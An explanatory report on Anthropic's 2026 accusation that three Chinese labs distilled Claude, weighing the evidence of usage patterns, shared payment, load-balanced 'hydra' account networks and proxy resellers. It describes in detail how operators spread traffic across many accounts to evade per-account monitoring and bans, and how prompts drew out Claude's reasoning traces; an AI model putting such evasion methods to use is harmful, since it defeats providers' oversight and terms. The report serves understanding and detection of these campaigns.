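# How Anthropic Detected the Distillation of Claude and Attributed It to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

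## What Anthropic alleged and the terms needed to follow it

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that the three labs had together drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request to Claude and its reply. A fraudulent account is one opened or used under false pretences to get round Anthropic's rules.

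All three labs develop their own AI models, and Moonshot's are called Kimi. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that none of the labs immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment. Seven months later, when the US government was making a similar charge, China's commerce ministry replied that the charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

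Anthropic had announced no lawsuit by the day after the post, so the public did not have the documents that a court case might have produced. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a largely sceptical response online. Commentators pointed to Anthropic's own record with other people's data, including a $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That criticism is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether the three labs did what it described.

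### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Suppose a developer has 10,000 small programming tasks, such as writing a function that removes duplicates from a list without changing its order. The developer sends each task to the teacher and saves the solution. The developer then shows the student each task and adjusts the student's internal numbers to make it more likely to reply with the teacher's solution.

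The adjustment works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a task x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the sum

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the task and the answer so far. A student that gives that token a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the sum; one that gives it 0.6 adds about 0.5. After enough pairs, the student also gets better at similar tasks that were not in the set.

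Besides supplying answers to copy, Claude served as a grader in the campaigns that Anthropic described. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the code runs and whether it handles an empty list. The developer uses the score in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A teacher can also invent the tasks, and Anthropic said that labs wanted tens of thousands of them for the same kind of training. Either method can train a student without using any solutions written by the teacher.

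Developers particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer (also called chain of thought), because a student model can then imitate the method as well as the result. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out. Because this text is reconstructed afterward, it may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be used for training.

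Distillation is not improper in itself. Large models are expensive to run, and AI labs routinely distil their own into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic said in the same post. The NSA, CISA and FBI also accept the technique as legitimate and useful in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that accuses all three labs. Anthropic objects to illicit distillation, which its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy one model's capabilities into another without permission from the first model's owner. A provider can measure the scale of such a campaign from its own records and knows whom it has authorised, but it cannot directly observe the copying, which happens on somebody else's computers.

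### The rules that Anthropic says the labs broke

Anthropic said that the campaigns violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions. Two sets of terms could apply. The Commercial Terms cover the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the relevant clause. The clause forbids customers to use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", or to resell access without Anthropic's express approval. An older version on Anthropic's website includes the ban on training but not the one on resale.

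Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 2025, covers people who use the chat app and similarly bans training and resale. It also requires users to give correct account information and forbids automated access except through an API key or with Anthropic's explicit permission.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic had not confirmed whether the labs used the API, the chat app or Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Anthropic's post, the labs used proxy services that resell access to Claude through accounts they control, and these services spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms. Which product the labs used matters little to whether they breached Anthropic's terms, since both sets of terms ban using Claude to train a competitor.

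The ban covers only models that compete with Claude. Customers own what Claude writes for them, and Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows them to use it to train other models, such as tools that sort content or judge the mood of a text, but not general-purpose chatbots. So two customers can send Claude identical requests and only one of them may be breaking the terms. A shop may ask Claude to mark 50,000 product reviews as happy or angry and train a review sorter on the labels. A rival lab that sends the same reviews and uses the labels to train its chatbot breaks the terms.

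Anthropic's regional restrictions bar commercial sales of Claude in China, citing national security. For a time, Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this by excluding any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the entity operates. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company may not use Claude, even if all its staff are in Singapore. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons for the change, five months before it accused the three labs.

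A Chinese lab had no permitted way to buy access to Claude for any purpose, even for help with its own website. False accounts and the use of resellers therefore show that someone was evading Anthropic's rules, but they are little evidence of what that person wanted the replies for.

### Three campaigns of very different size

The shares below are percentages of 16.55 million, the sum of Anthropic's separate figures for each lab. They are approximate because each figure is a minimum, and they add up to 101% because of rounding.

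| Lab | Exchanges | Share | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | Reasoning on many kinds of task; grading by rubric; rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 21% | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |

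An "agentic" model works through a job in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and decides what to do next from the results. Orchestration means choosing and combining those tools. Computer use means operating a computer much as a person would, and computer vision means interpreting images. The politically sensitive queries in DeepSeek's row were about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, and the requests to Claude were for versions that would be safe under censorship.

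In February, Anthropic attributed nearly 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the total would still be more than 16 million. DeepSeek drew the most attention, although it had the least traffic of the three. Anthropic listed it first, which Lambert put down to its being the household name for Chinese AI in the United States; he called the extent of its use "actually quite small". The balance has since changed. In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in just 14 days of July 2026, about 80 times the February figure, and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July.

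Counts of exchanges are also a poor measure of how much a lab could have learned. An agentic coding job may take dozens of steps, each with its own request and reply, while a grading request can take a single exchange. If a typical coding job took 20 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would amount to 650,000 jobs. Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges or the start and end dates for any of the three campaigns. It also did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts each lab used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. The average across all three campaigns is about 690 exchanges per account, but without the dates nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that was heavy or light use.

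### Detection, attribution and use

The accusation bundles together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Detection is the claim that a set of accounts acted together in a way that suggests distillation. Anthropic cited usage patterns as evidence: large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few capabilities and, in DeepSeek's case, synchronised traffic and shared payment methods across accounts.

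Attribution is the claim that a particular lab was behind those accounts. As evidence, Anthropic cited matching IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections), request metadata (data recorded about a request other than its text), signs of shared technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

Use is the claim that the lab trained its own models on Claude's replies. Anthropic based this claim on the content of the requests, which it judged well suited to producing training data, and on the MiniMax campaign, which it said it had followed from data generation to the launch of the resulting model.

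Any of these can be true while another is false. Thousands of accounts may act in coordination because one reseller runs them all for unrelated customers. A lab's engineers may run a group of accounts but use Claude only for everyday programming. A lab can also train on Claude's replies without running any accounts, because some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations, as Anthropic reported in September.

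The same distinctions determine what Anthropic must show for each breach. It can show that an account is false without knowing who is behind it. To show that a Chinese company broke the regional restrictions, it has to identify the company, but it doesn't need to know what the company did with the replies. The ban on training a competitor depends on purpose, so evidence of how the replies were used matters most there, but Anthropic has the least direct view of that use. Its wording reflects this difference. In the February post, Anthropic attributes each campaign to a lab with "high confidence". It wrote that DeepSeek's aim in having politically sensitive queries reworded was "likely" to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

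Anthropic said it was publishing its findings so that everyone with a stake in the outcome would have the evidence, and that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The public post describes the evidence but includes no IP addresses, account records or logs, and its one sample prompt only approximates the real ones. Anthropic also did not publish any test of the three labs' finished models for signs that they had learned from Claude.

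## Usage patterns across accounts

In its February post, Anthropic listed three hallmarks of a distillation attack: a very large number of requests about a few subjects, prompts that repeat the same pattern, and the kind of content most useful for training a model. It said the traffic from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus.

The post illustrates this with one prompt, an approximation of those that Anthropic saw. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst who combines statistics with knowledge of the field, to draw its findings from real data, to go beyond summaries and charts, and to explain its reasoning in full. A retailer could send the same instructions with a spreadsheet to find out why returns rose in March, and Anthropic accepted that such a prompt may look harmless on its own. It drew its conclusion from seeing variations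 of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

Tens of thousands of repetitions can be normal for a single business customer. Instructions don't carry over from one Claude API request to the next, so software that uses Claude usually sends the same ones every time. If the retailer built a tool for 200 store managers and each asked five questions a day, one account would send the data-analyst prompt 30,000 times in a month. The repetition is strange only when it comes from hundreds of accounts whose owners appear unrelated.

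### Why one account shows so little

The February average of about 690 exchanges per account would be 23 a day over one month, or fewer than eight a day over three months. In September, Anthropic published enough data on some later campaigns to calculate a daily rate.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relaying its own customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
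| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |

The rates are approximate because several of the counts are minimums. Alibaba's accounts were busy enough at the peak that a cap on requests per account might have caught them. Moonshot's accounts made only about six requests a day, and a cap low enough to catch them would also block a large part of Anthropic's ordinary customers.

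Heavy use alone does not identify a distillation account either. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), a paper on the abuse of AI services, models a distillation account and a legitimate heavy user. The distillation account makes about 132 requests a day (four sessions of 33) and the legitimate user about 125 (five of 25). They differ more in regularity. The distillation account's prompts vary much less in phrasing, and its requests come about three seconds apart, while the legitimate user's come about twelve seconds apart and less evenly. The paper assumes these values rather than measuring real customers, and its legitimate user mostly works outside the API. A company's overnight script would also send similar prompts at short, even intervals, so regularity distinguishes a distiller from a person typing better than from another program.

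To compare accounts, a provider must first recognise when two differently worded prompts are variants of one template. A common method converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and then looks for clusters. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations by theme to study how people use Claude. In September 2024 the tool helped the company find a network of automated accounts that used similarly built prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company removed the whole network because of the pattern across conversations.

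The same work gives a rough idea of how varied normal use is. In a sample of a million conversations from the chat app, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Several hundred unrelated people who nearly all wanted one kind of help would be very unusual by comparison. Use that narrow would be normal for a single company, though, since a firm that sells an invoice reader may use Claude only to read invoices. The figures are also from 2024, and API traffic may look quite different.

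Anthropic has not said whether it used Clio on the three labs. In February it mentioned classifiers (programs that sort requests or accounts into suspicious and ordinary), behavioural fingerprinting (recognising an actor by how it uses a service) and tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts. It did not explain how any of them work. An outside study supports the general approach. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that monitors that checked accounts one at a time caught almost none of the simulated campaigns that a monitor that checked accounts as a group caught in most weeks.

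### What coincidence can explain

Suppose that one ordinary account in 100,000 would happen to use some version of the data-analyst template. The rate is invented, as Anthropic published none. Among a million accounts, the expected number of users is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

If each account's owner chooses independently, the number of accounts using the template will usually fall within about three (roughly the square root of 10) of the expected 10. Twenty or more would occur by chance in about one such population in 290, and the probability of 500 or more is about 10⁻⁶³⁸. The conclusion hardly depends on the invented rate. If the template were ten times as popular, the expected number would be 100 and the typical variation 10, so 500 would still be far too many to attribute to chance.

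Smaller groups need more caution because a provider tests many templates. If it checked 10,000 templates, each with an expected 10 users, about 35 should have 20 or more users by chance alone. Groups of several hundred, the size Anthropic described, do not have this problem.

The calculation rules out independent choice, so the 500 accounts got the template from a common source. That source could be a lab, but it could also be a popular tutorial or an app. For example, a free spreadsheet add-in could supply the data-analyst instructions while each user pays for Claude through their own account. If 500 people used it five times on each of 20 working days, Anthropic would receive 50,000 near-identical data-analysis prompts in a month. The common source therefore doesn't establish why the accounts were sending the prompts.

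This difficulty is practical as well as logical. Khilar points out that hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and that companies run scripts that send templated prompts from several accounts. In one test, small groups of accounts worked through a standard set of school maths problems, as a customer might when evaluating a model. They set off the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

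The add-in's users would have little in common apart from the add-in. They would pay with their own cards, work at their own hours and paste in their own spreadsheets. Evidence that the accounts shared something strangers have no reason to share, such as a payment card, would therefore be a much stronger sign of coordination than another thousand copies of the prompt.

### Signs of a single operator

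Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts produced synchronised traffic. It cited identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as signs of "load balancing".

Load balancing means spreading work over several accounts or machines so that none is overloaded. AI providers limit how many requests an account can make in a given time. If each account is limited to 20 requests a minute, an operator sending 300 a minute needs at least 15 accounts. A program keeps all the requests in one queue and passes each to an account that is under its limit. If the provider blocks one account, the others take over its share. Anthropic listed higher throughput, better reliability and avoiding detection as the likely aims.

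Such a program leaves traces in the timing of its requests, whatever their content. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of eight worker processes that send requests from a shared queue through 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next request through another account. No more than eight accounts can be busy at once, and the number stays close to eight if the workers pause only briefly between requests. Forty unrelated customers who were each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight busy accounts, but the number would vary more, mostly between about three and thirteen.

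Anthropic published no timings, so it is unclear whether "synchronized" meant this kind of turn-taking or accounts that started and stopped together. Either would be good evidence that the accounts shared machinery, but not of what the machinery was for, and two of the three aims Anthropic listed are ordinary. A legitimate company with more work than one account can handle may also spread it over several. Khilar included such a company, with four workers and ten accounts, in the experiments because its traffic looks exactly like a campaign's.

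Shared payment methods are harder to explain innocently than shared prompts, because strangers can copy prompts from each other online but don't normally share a working card number. A university department or marketing agency might pay for thirty accounts with one card, but the provider can usually ask the customer and get a sensible answer. When the accounts have unrelated names and false details, a shared payment method is strong evidence that one party set them up.

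A shared payment method is stronger evidence that one party paid for several accounts than it is of who that party was. The buyer may be a reseller with many customers. Anthropic reported in September that resellers also open accounts with stolen cards, in which case the name on the card is a victim's. Anthropic did not say how many of DeepSeek's accounts shared a payment method, or whether it had traced any payment back to the company.

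Moonshot's campaign was less uniform. Anthropic says Moonshot used several routes to Claude, and that the variety of account types made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. In its post, Anthropic does not list Moonshot's account types, but it says fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes.

A student account, a start-up's API account and an account with an outside cloud company can differ in their sign-up details, usage limits and means of payment. A cloud customer typically pays the cloud company, so Anthropic may never see the card. If an operator divides 500 accounts evenly among ten types, an analyst who examines each type separately will find ten clusters of 50, each of which might be a class of students or a small firm. The analyst will find the single cluster of 500 only by comparing prompts across all ten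 types. That comparison is harder because the same job can look different in a chat window and in an API request.

For MiniMax, the post describes no shared payment cards or matching schedules. The closest thing to a sign of coordination is that nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Many legitimate developers also switch on the first day, so the move would be more informative if Anthropic had published the share of its other heavy users who did the same.

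### Requests that resemble training data

The match between the requests and useful training material is the hallmark that gives the most direct evidence of purpose, but this evidence is weak for much of the traffic. Anthropic said that the labs targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding because these set Claude apart from other models, though customers pay for Claude for the same reason. Programmers routinely ask Claude to fix a program, for instance, and such a request also makes a good training example.

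DeepSeek's requests for the reasoning behind a completed response are more unusual, because someone who only wants an answer would already have it. A developer training a model needs the reasoning too, since the question, reasoning and answer together form a complete training example. Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign. According to The Hacker News, Google similarly reported that more than 100,000 prompts targeted the reasoning of its own model, Gemini.

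Some customers have legitimate reasons to ask for written-out reasoning. A publisher with 8,000 maths exercises and a list of answers might have Claude write the worked solutions, and its requests would closely resemble DeepSeek's. An accountant may need an explanation to show a client. Such innocent explanations are less plausible when the sender is plainly trying to extract the model's hidden reasoning. In a later case that Anthropic described, one lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for drawing out Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude put its reasoning between text tags before the answer. A program can easily use such tags to separate the reasoning from the answer, and Anthropic said that Alibaba converted the results into training data.

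Rubric grading is more ambiguous. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's grading tasks made Claude function as a reward model, the usual name for a grader in reinforcement learning. A single training pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, requires 16,000 grades. But companies also use one model to grade another just to test how well it works. A bank that has Claude grade its customer-service chatbot's answers to 500 questions against a rubric every night will send 15,000 grading requests in a month.

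The two uses should look different over time. Each time the bank returns to the same 500 questions, it has one new answer to each. A reinforcement learning run produces many attempts at each task, and those attempts should improve as the student model learns. Anthropic could have checked its records for this difference, but it does not say in the post whether it did.

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek was extremely unlikely to have used Claude in a live training run with access spread over so many accounts, and that the lab seemed to be experimenting with rubrics. A live run has to wait for its scores, so a grader that may disappear whenever Anthropic bans an account is a poor choice. DeepSeek could still have had Claude grade saved answers and then trained on the best ones. The grading requests fit this about as well as they fit Anthropic's description, and they also fit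 ordinary evaluation.

DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller than those of the other two labs. Lambert guessed at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave him 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, he cited a 20-billion-token dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. If his guess is about right, the two labs had enough for a serious training effort. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, which Lambert thought barely amounted to a substantial experiment. DeepSeek's campaign has the most suggestive prompts and the clearest signs of coordination, but it is a poor example of the massive volume that Anthropic counts as a hallmark.

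Even a firm finding that somebody was producing training data would not establish that the use was prohibited. Lambert called synthetic data, which is training data written by a model, arguably the most useful tool in an AI researcher's daily work. He added that most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to clean and refine data that the developer already has. For example, Anthropic's terms allow a shop to train a review sorter on Claude's labels, but that shop would also send a large volume of repetitive requests on one narrow subject and put every reply into a training set.

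The wider industry also has difficulty distinguishing distillation attacks from legitimate use. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls distillation dual-use and says that the Forum does not want to discourage legitimate uses. *AI Distillation Attacks*, in which the think tank IAPS argues for government intervention, defines an attack by the intent to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. A provider cannot determine intent from a prompt and has to infer it from who the customer is, which is one reason why Anthropic's case depends so heavily on the identity of the three labs.

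### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic named the signs but gave none of the numbers needed to weigh them. It did not say how similar two prompts had to be to count as variants, or how many accounts had to share a template before it investigated. It also did not say how many innocent groups, such as companies, classes or users of a popular app, its methods had flagged, or how it had cleared them. Anthropic later put its classifiers' false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases they wrongly flag, below 0.1% (quoted in Khilar). That rate applies to the classifiers it ran later in the year, not to the analysis behind the February accusations.

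These numbers matter because the case depends on several signs together. Suppose that, among groups of accounts with a shared template, there is one distillation campaign for every 50 innocent groups, and that 80% of campaigns use shared payment methods, compared with 4% of innocent groups. Finding a shared payment method then multiplies the odds of a campaign by 20. If 60% of campaigns ask for reconstructed reasoning, compared with 6% of innocent groups, finding such requests multiplies the odds by another 10. Together, the two signs raise the odds of a campaign from 1:50 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

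That result assumes the two signs are unrelated among innocent customers, which may be wrong. A university laboratory that pays for thirty accounts with one card is also the kind of customer that studies how models reason. If half of the innocent groups with a shared card also asked for reasoning, the second sign would multiply the odds by only 1.2, and the probability of a campaign would be about 32%. All of these rates are made up. Anthropic has the records to estimate the real rates and may well have found that they support its conclusion much more strongly, but outsiders can't check.

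It would also help to know how many of the 24,000 accounts each lab used. If Moonshot's "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, its accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, while the remaining 23,000 or so averaged under 600. Moonshot's accounts may therefore have stood out individually, even though their variety hid the connection between them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have come from 100 accounts with 1,500 each, which a check on single accounts might have caught, or from 10,000 accounts with 15 each, which only a comparison across accounts could have revealed.

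## Proxy services and what they conceal

In its February post, Anthropic said that all three labs reached Claude through proxy services, which their Chinese customers call transfer stations. These services use their own accounts and payment methods to resell access to many customers. The account details Anthropic records may therefore describe only the reseller, not the customer who wrote the prompt.

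### One request, from customer to Claude and back

Suppose a programmer in Chengdu wants Claude to work out why a payroll program fails one of its tests. The programmer first pays a reseller, usually in yuan through WeChat or Alipay (Qian, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, 2026). Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of 100 such services also accept cryptocurrency. In return, the reseller issues the programmer its own key, a kind of password for software, so Anthropic has no record of the key or the payment.

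The programmer's software then sends the request to the reseller's server. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a server checks the customer's key, picks an account from the reseller's pool, attaches that account's credentials and opens a new connection to the AI provider. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the reseller, which can read the whole request and see the address it came from.

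Anthropic sees only the second connection. This includes the text of the request, the time it arrived, the version of Claude it is for, and the account, with whatever name and payment details the reseller supplied. The visible IP address belongs to the reseller's server or to another relay. The text might still reveal the programmer's identity, for example if the payroll code contains the employer's name. Anthropic says that request metadata helped it get past the proxies in February.

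Claude's reply returns by the same route. The reseller records how many tokens the request used, charges the customer and passes the reply on. Anthropic cannot see whether the reseller altered the reply, kept a copy or sold it.

The chain can also be longer. Qian describes secondary resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it, so the business that holds the Claude account may know only the reseller it sold to. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. In Moonshot's case, a request went from a Kimi user to Moonshot, then to Claude through a proxy network whose accounts mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic could correctly trace such a request to Moonshot even though a Kimi user had written the prompt.

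### The hydra cluster

Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters", after the monster in Greek myth that regrew its lost heads. The operator spreads traffic over many accounts, some on Anthropic's own API and some on outside cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans an account, the operator replaces it, and the rest of the network keeps running.

Banned accounts can be replaced quickly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind an unauthorised platform for life-science researchers and worked with partners to take down its relays, but the operator was back within days.

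Constant replacement also makes account totals hard to interpret. If a network keeps 100 accounts running and each lasts two days before Anthropic bans it, the network will use 3,000 accounts in 60 days. Anthropic counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but far fewer may have been active at any one time.

The largest proxy network in the February post ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic does not say whether these are among the 24,000 accounts used in the three campaigns. If they all are, one network supplied over 80% of those accounts. If none are, the network was carrying distillation traffic for someone the post does not identify.

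Anthropic said that this network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests "to make detection harder". Mixing would have that effect, but any reseller with many customers would mix their requests, whether or not it wanted to hide anything. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, mistook a broad grey market for something a few labs had designed. Professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists all use the same services. The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, because its post described the proxies as commercial services with other customers.

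### Several customers on one account

Suppose a reseller with 20,000 accounts handles a million requests a day and sends each one through an account chosen at random. A lab sends 50,000 of the requests, or 5%. The average account carries 50 requests a day, of which 2.5 come from the lab. The probability that an account carries none of the lab's requests is

e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08.

The lab's traffic therefore passes through about 92% of the pool, or about 18,400 accounts, even though 95% of the requests come from other people. If a second lab sends the same amount of traffic, about 84% of the accounts will carry requests from both labs on the same day.

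Assigning whole accounts in a pool like this to particular labs makes little sense, so an investigator has to attribute individual requests. Real pools may be easier to sort out. Xie and colleagues note that some services keep a customer's session on the same account, which would mean fewer customers share each one. Anthropic said that the three labs generated the 16 million exchanges, but did not explain how it had separated them from other customers' requests on any shared accounts.

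Anthropic's September report says that some accounts in the pools Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assigned each account to one company would have blamed Alibaba for the other two companies' traffic. Anthropic distinguished the companies' traffic, so it can evidently separate the customers in a shared pool at least some of the time.

Multiple customers can also share a single account. Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for virus research and found that a reseller was relaying requests through it for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, the customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, while the work on the grant application took only about an hour.

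The sign-up details can point to someone with no part in the traffic. Besides stolen cards, resellers use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the requests appear under the victim's name. Alibaba's first pool used residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections, so the visible address may belong to an uninvolved household.

A reseller that pays for its accounts with a few cards and spreads its customers' requests across those accounts would also produce the signs of coordination that Anthropic saw in the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. To trace the requests past the account operator to DeepSeek, Anthropic needed evidence about the requests themselves or the people who sent them.

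### What outsiders have measured

The market is large. In *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, Markovic (2026) reported that the security firm Team Cymru had confirmed 10,867 relay servers from eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 hosting networks. In one cluster in the United States, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays.

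About 99% of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related open-source programs. Two pools of accounts may therefore show signs of the same software because their operators downloaded the same program, so such a match is poor evidence that the pools share an owner.

Team Cymru also found 17 relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. The relays uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't confirm distillation because they couldn't read the traffic. The ratio is weak evidence either way, because coding tools resend the earlier conversation and the relevant files with each request, so ordinary programming also uploads far more than it downloads.

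*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed study of what resellers deliver. The researchers use the term "shadow API" for a service that sells indirect access to closed models in restricted regions, using its own credentials and without documenting where the access comes from. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from two AI conferences held in 2024. They found 92 projects that called language models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until no new services appeared. In total, they found 17 services, used in 187 papers.

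The researchers tested eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at each of three popular services, 24 combinations in all. For each, they asked a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. In another three, the model seemed to be the right one, but its answers were unusually far from the official version's. In tests on known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of those that were correctly labelled, so such errors would account for only about one of the 11.

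Two services sold GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, but returned answers that resembled those of a small open model from China. Some apparent substitutions weren't downgrades. For example, one service's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5. The 46% figure covers three services and cannot be extended to the whole market, and the study did not test Claude.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did include Claude in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They sent knowledge questions through 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged full price or more gave answers different enough to be flagged for at least one model. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay-model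 pairs gained or lost a flag.

These substitutions do not inflate Anthropic's count, because a request that a reseller diverts to another model never reaches Claude. However, a lab that buys cheap access cannot assume that its "Claude" training data came from Claude.

Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing. Tracing an account to a reseller may therefore lead only to an anonymous person and a website that has shut down. The researchers found the services through academic papers, so some customers use them to run experiments, and their repetitive prompts can resemble a distiller's.

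A reseller may create some of the similarity between prompts. If it adds the same long instructions to every request, hundreds of unrelated customers will seem to share a template. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether the relays had added text or overstated the usage.

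### The trade in stored conversations

A reseller can read and keep everything that passes through its server. A long coding session is useful for training because it contains a real problem, the model's attempts to solve it and often a sign of which attempt worked. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers' real profit came from these records and that cheap access was meant to attract customers. Qian wrote in May 2026 that systematic sale of the records "remains unverified".

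The following month, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some transfer stations secretly kept users' data and sold it to model makers for training. The magazine China News Weekly reported the warning in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) and quoted a Shanghai lawyer, Shao Shiwei, who described sales of complete conversations, especially about programming. The ministry had no obvious reason to support an American company's complaint, but it did want to discourage people from using unlicensed services. The magazine's account of the warning doesn't name any buyers or sellers.

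Outside tests cannot show whether a reseller stores conversations, because one that does can still return a perfect answer. They do show that some operators exploit what they can read. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 routers, 18 of which abused credentials found in their customers' traffic.

In September, Anthropic said that the training data of SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, included conversations with Claude bought from outside data vendors. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries that logged them. Anthropic did not publish the records or say how it knew of the purchase. It did report that SenseTime had used Claude to write the software for its distillation work, which may have let Anthropic see the data.

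Anthropic also said that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax probably built it to collect conversations for training. The choice of models only weakly supports that conclusion, because Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly and have less need for a reseller. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not name the shell company or publish the evidence that connects it to MiniMax.

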